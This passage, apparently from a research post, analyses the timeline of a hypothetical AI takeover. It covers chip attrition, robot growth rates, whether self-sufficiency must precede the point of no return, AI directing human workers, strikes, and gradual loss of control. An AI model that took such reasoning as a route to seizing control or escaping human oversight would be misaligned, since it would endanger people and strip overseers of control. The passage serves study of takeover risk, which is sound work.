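A large stock of chips might also last longer than any single chip. If a system began with 100 million chips and lost 5% of those remaining each year, it would still have about a million after 90 years. The system could then survive the decades Lee gives for restarting chip production, at least as far as chips are concerned.

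The robots are probably more fragile, because their moving parts wear out. Suppose the system starts with two robots, and the number changes by a fixed percentage each year after breakdowns and repairs. The years needed to reach a million robots would be:

ln(500,000) / ln(1 + growth rate)

| Yearly change in the number of robots | Time to reach a million |
|---|---|
| Doubles | 19 years |
| Grows by 10% | 138 years |
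| Grows by 2% | About 660 years |
| Shrinks by 10% | Never |

This invented example shows how fairly similar assumptions can produce estimates of decades, centuries or never. The result depends on whether robots can repair and build other robots faster than robots break down, and nobody has tested this with scavenged parts. A real system would probably start with more than two robots. Starting with 2,000 would save about ten years if the number doubled annually, but would not help if the number were shrinking.

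### When self-sufficiency counts

Self-sufficiency lengthens a takeover only if the system must be able to survive without people before it can take control. Suppose taking control of governments takes six months and becoming self-sufficient takes twelve years. If the system can rule while people keep the power stations running, the point of no return may come after six months. If it must become self-sufficient first, the takeover takes twelve and a half years, 25 times as long.

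A study by the research organisation RAND, as reported by The Sociable, lists the ability to operate without human maintainers among the conditions for AI to pose a true extinction threat. A system that killed everyone before it had this ability might not survive for long. That would deter a system that needed to keep running to achieve its goal, but perhaps not one that could achieve its goal before it stopped working.

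Existential Risk Observatory's reply to RAND, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, argues that there is "no hurry" once people have lost control, because the system could carry out the rest of its plan at any pace. If so, the years spent on robots and chip plants come after the point of no return and affect only how long people survive.

People could do the work that robots can't yet do. Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which an AI makes all the important decisions and directs human workers through cameras and earpieces. Lee thinks this would be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything cheaply. But he expects it would need tens of millions of people, far more than the thousands Cotra suggests, and he hopes they would refuse.

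An AI that depends on tens of millions of human workers is vulnerable to a general strike, provided the workers can organise one and survive without what the AI controls. If enough of them could refuse to work, the takeover might not yet be irreversible. Anyone who puts the point of no return before the AI is self-sufficient therefore has to explain why people would keep working. In Clymer's scenario, for example, the AI keeps its human helpers under constant watch.

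Self-sufficiency can also come first without being part of any plan. Companies might automate mines, power stations and chip plants because it is profitable. Planned Obsolescence describes a late stage in which every country relies on a fully automated military, and Cotra thinks AI systems could then take over easily if they wanted to. The years of construction would have been part of ordinary economic growth before the takeover began, so the execution time could be very short.

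In a gradual loss of control, the point of no return might come around the time AI becomes self-sufficient. Binder notes that governments would then no longer need their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers. People could lose their bargaining power somewhat earlier, if machines did most of the work governments cared about, or later, if elections and courts still constrained those in charge. Either way, how long this took would depend mostly on how fast people chose to build the machines.
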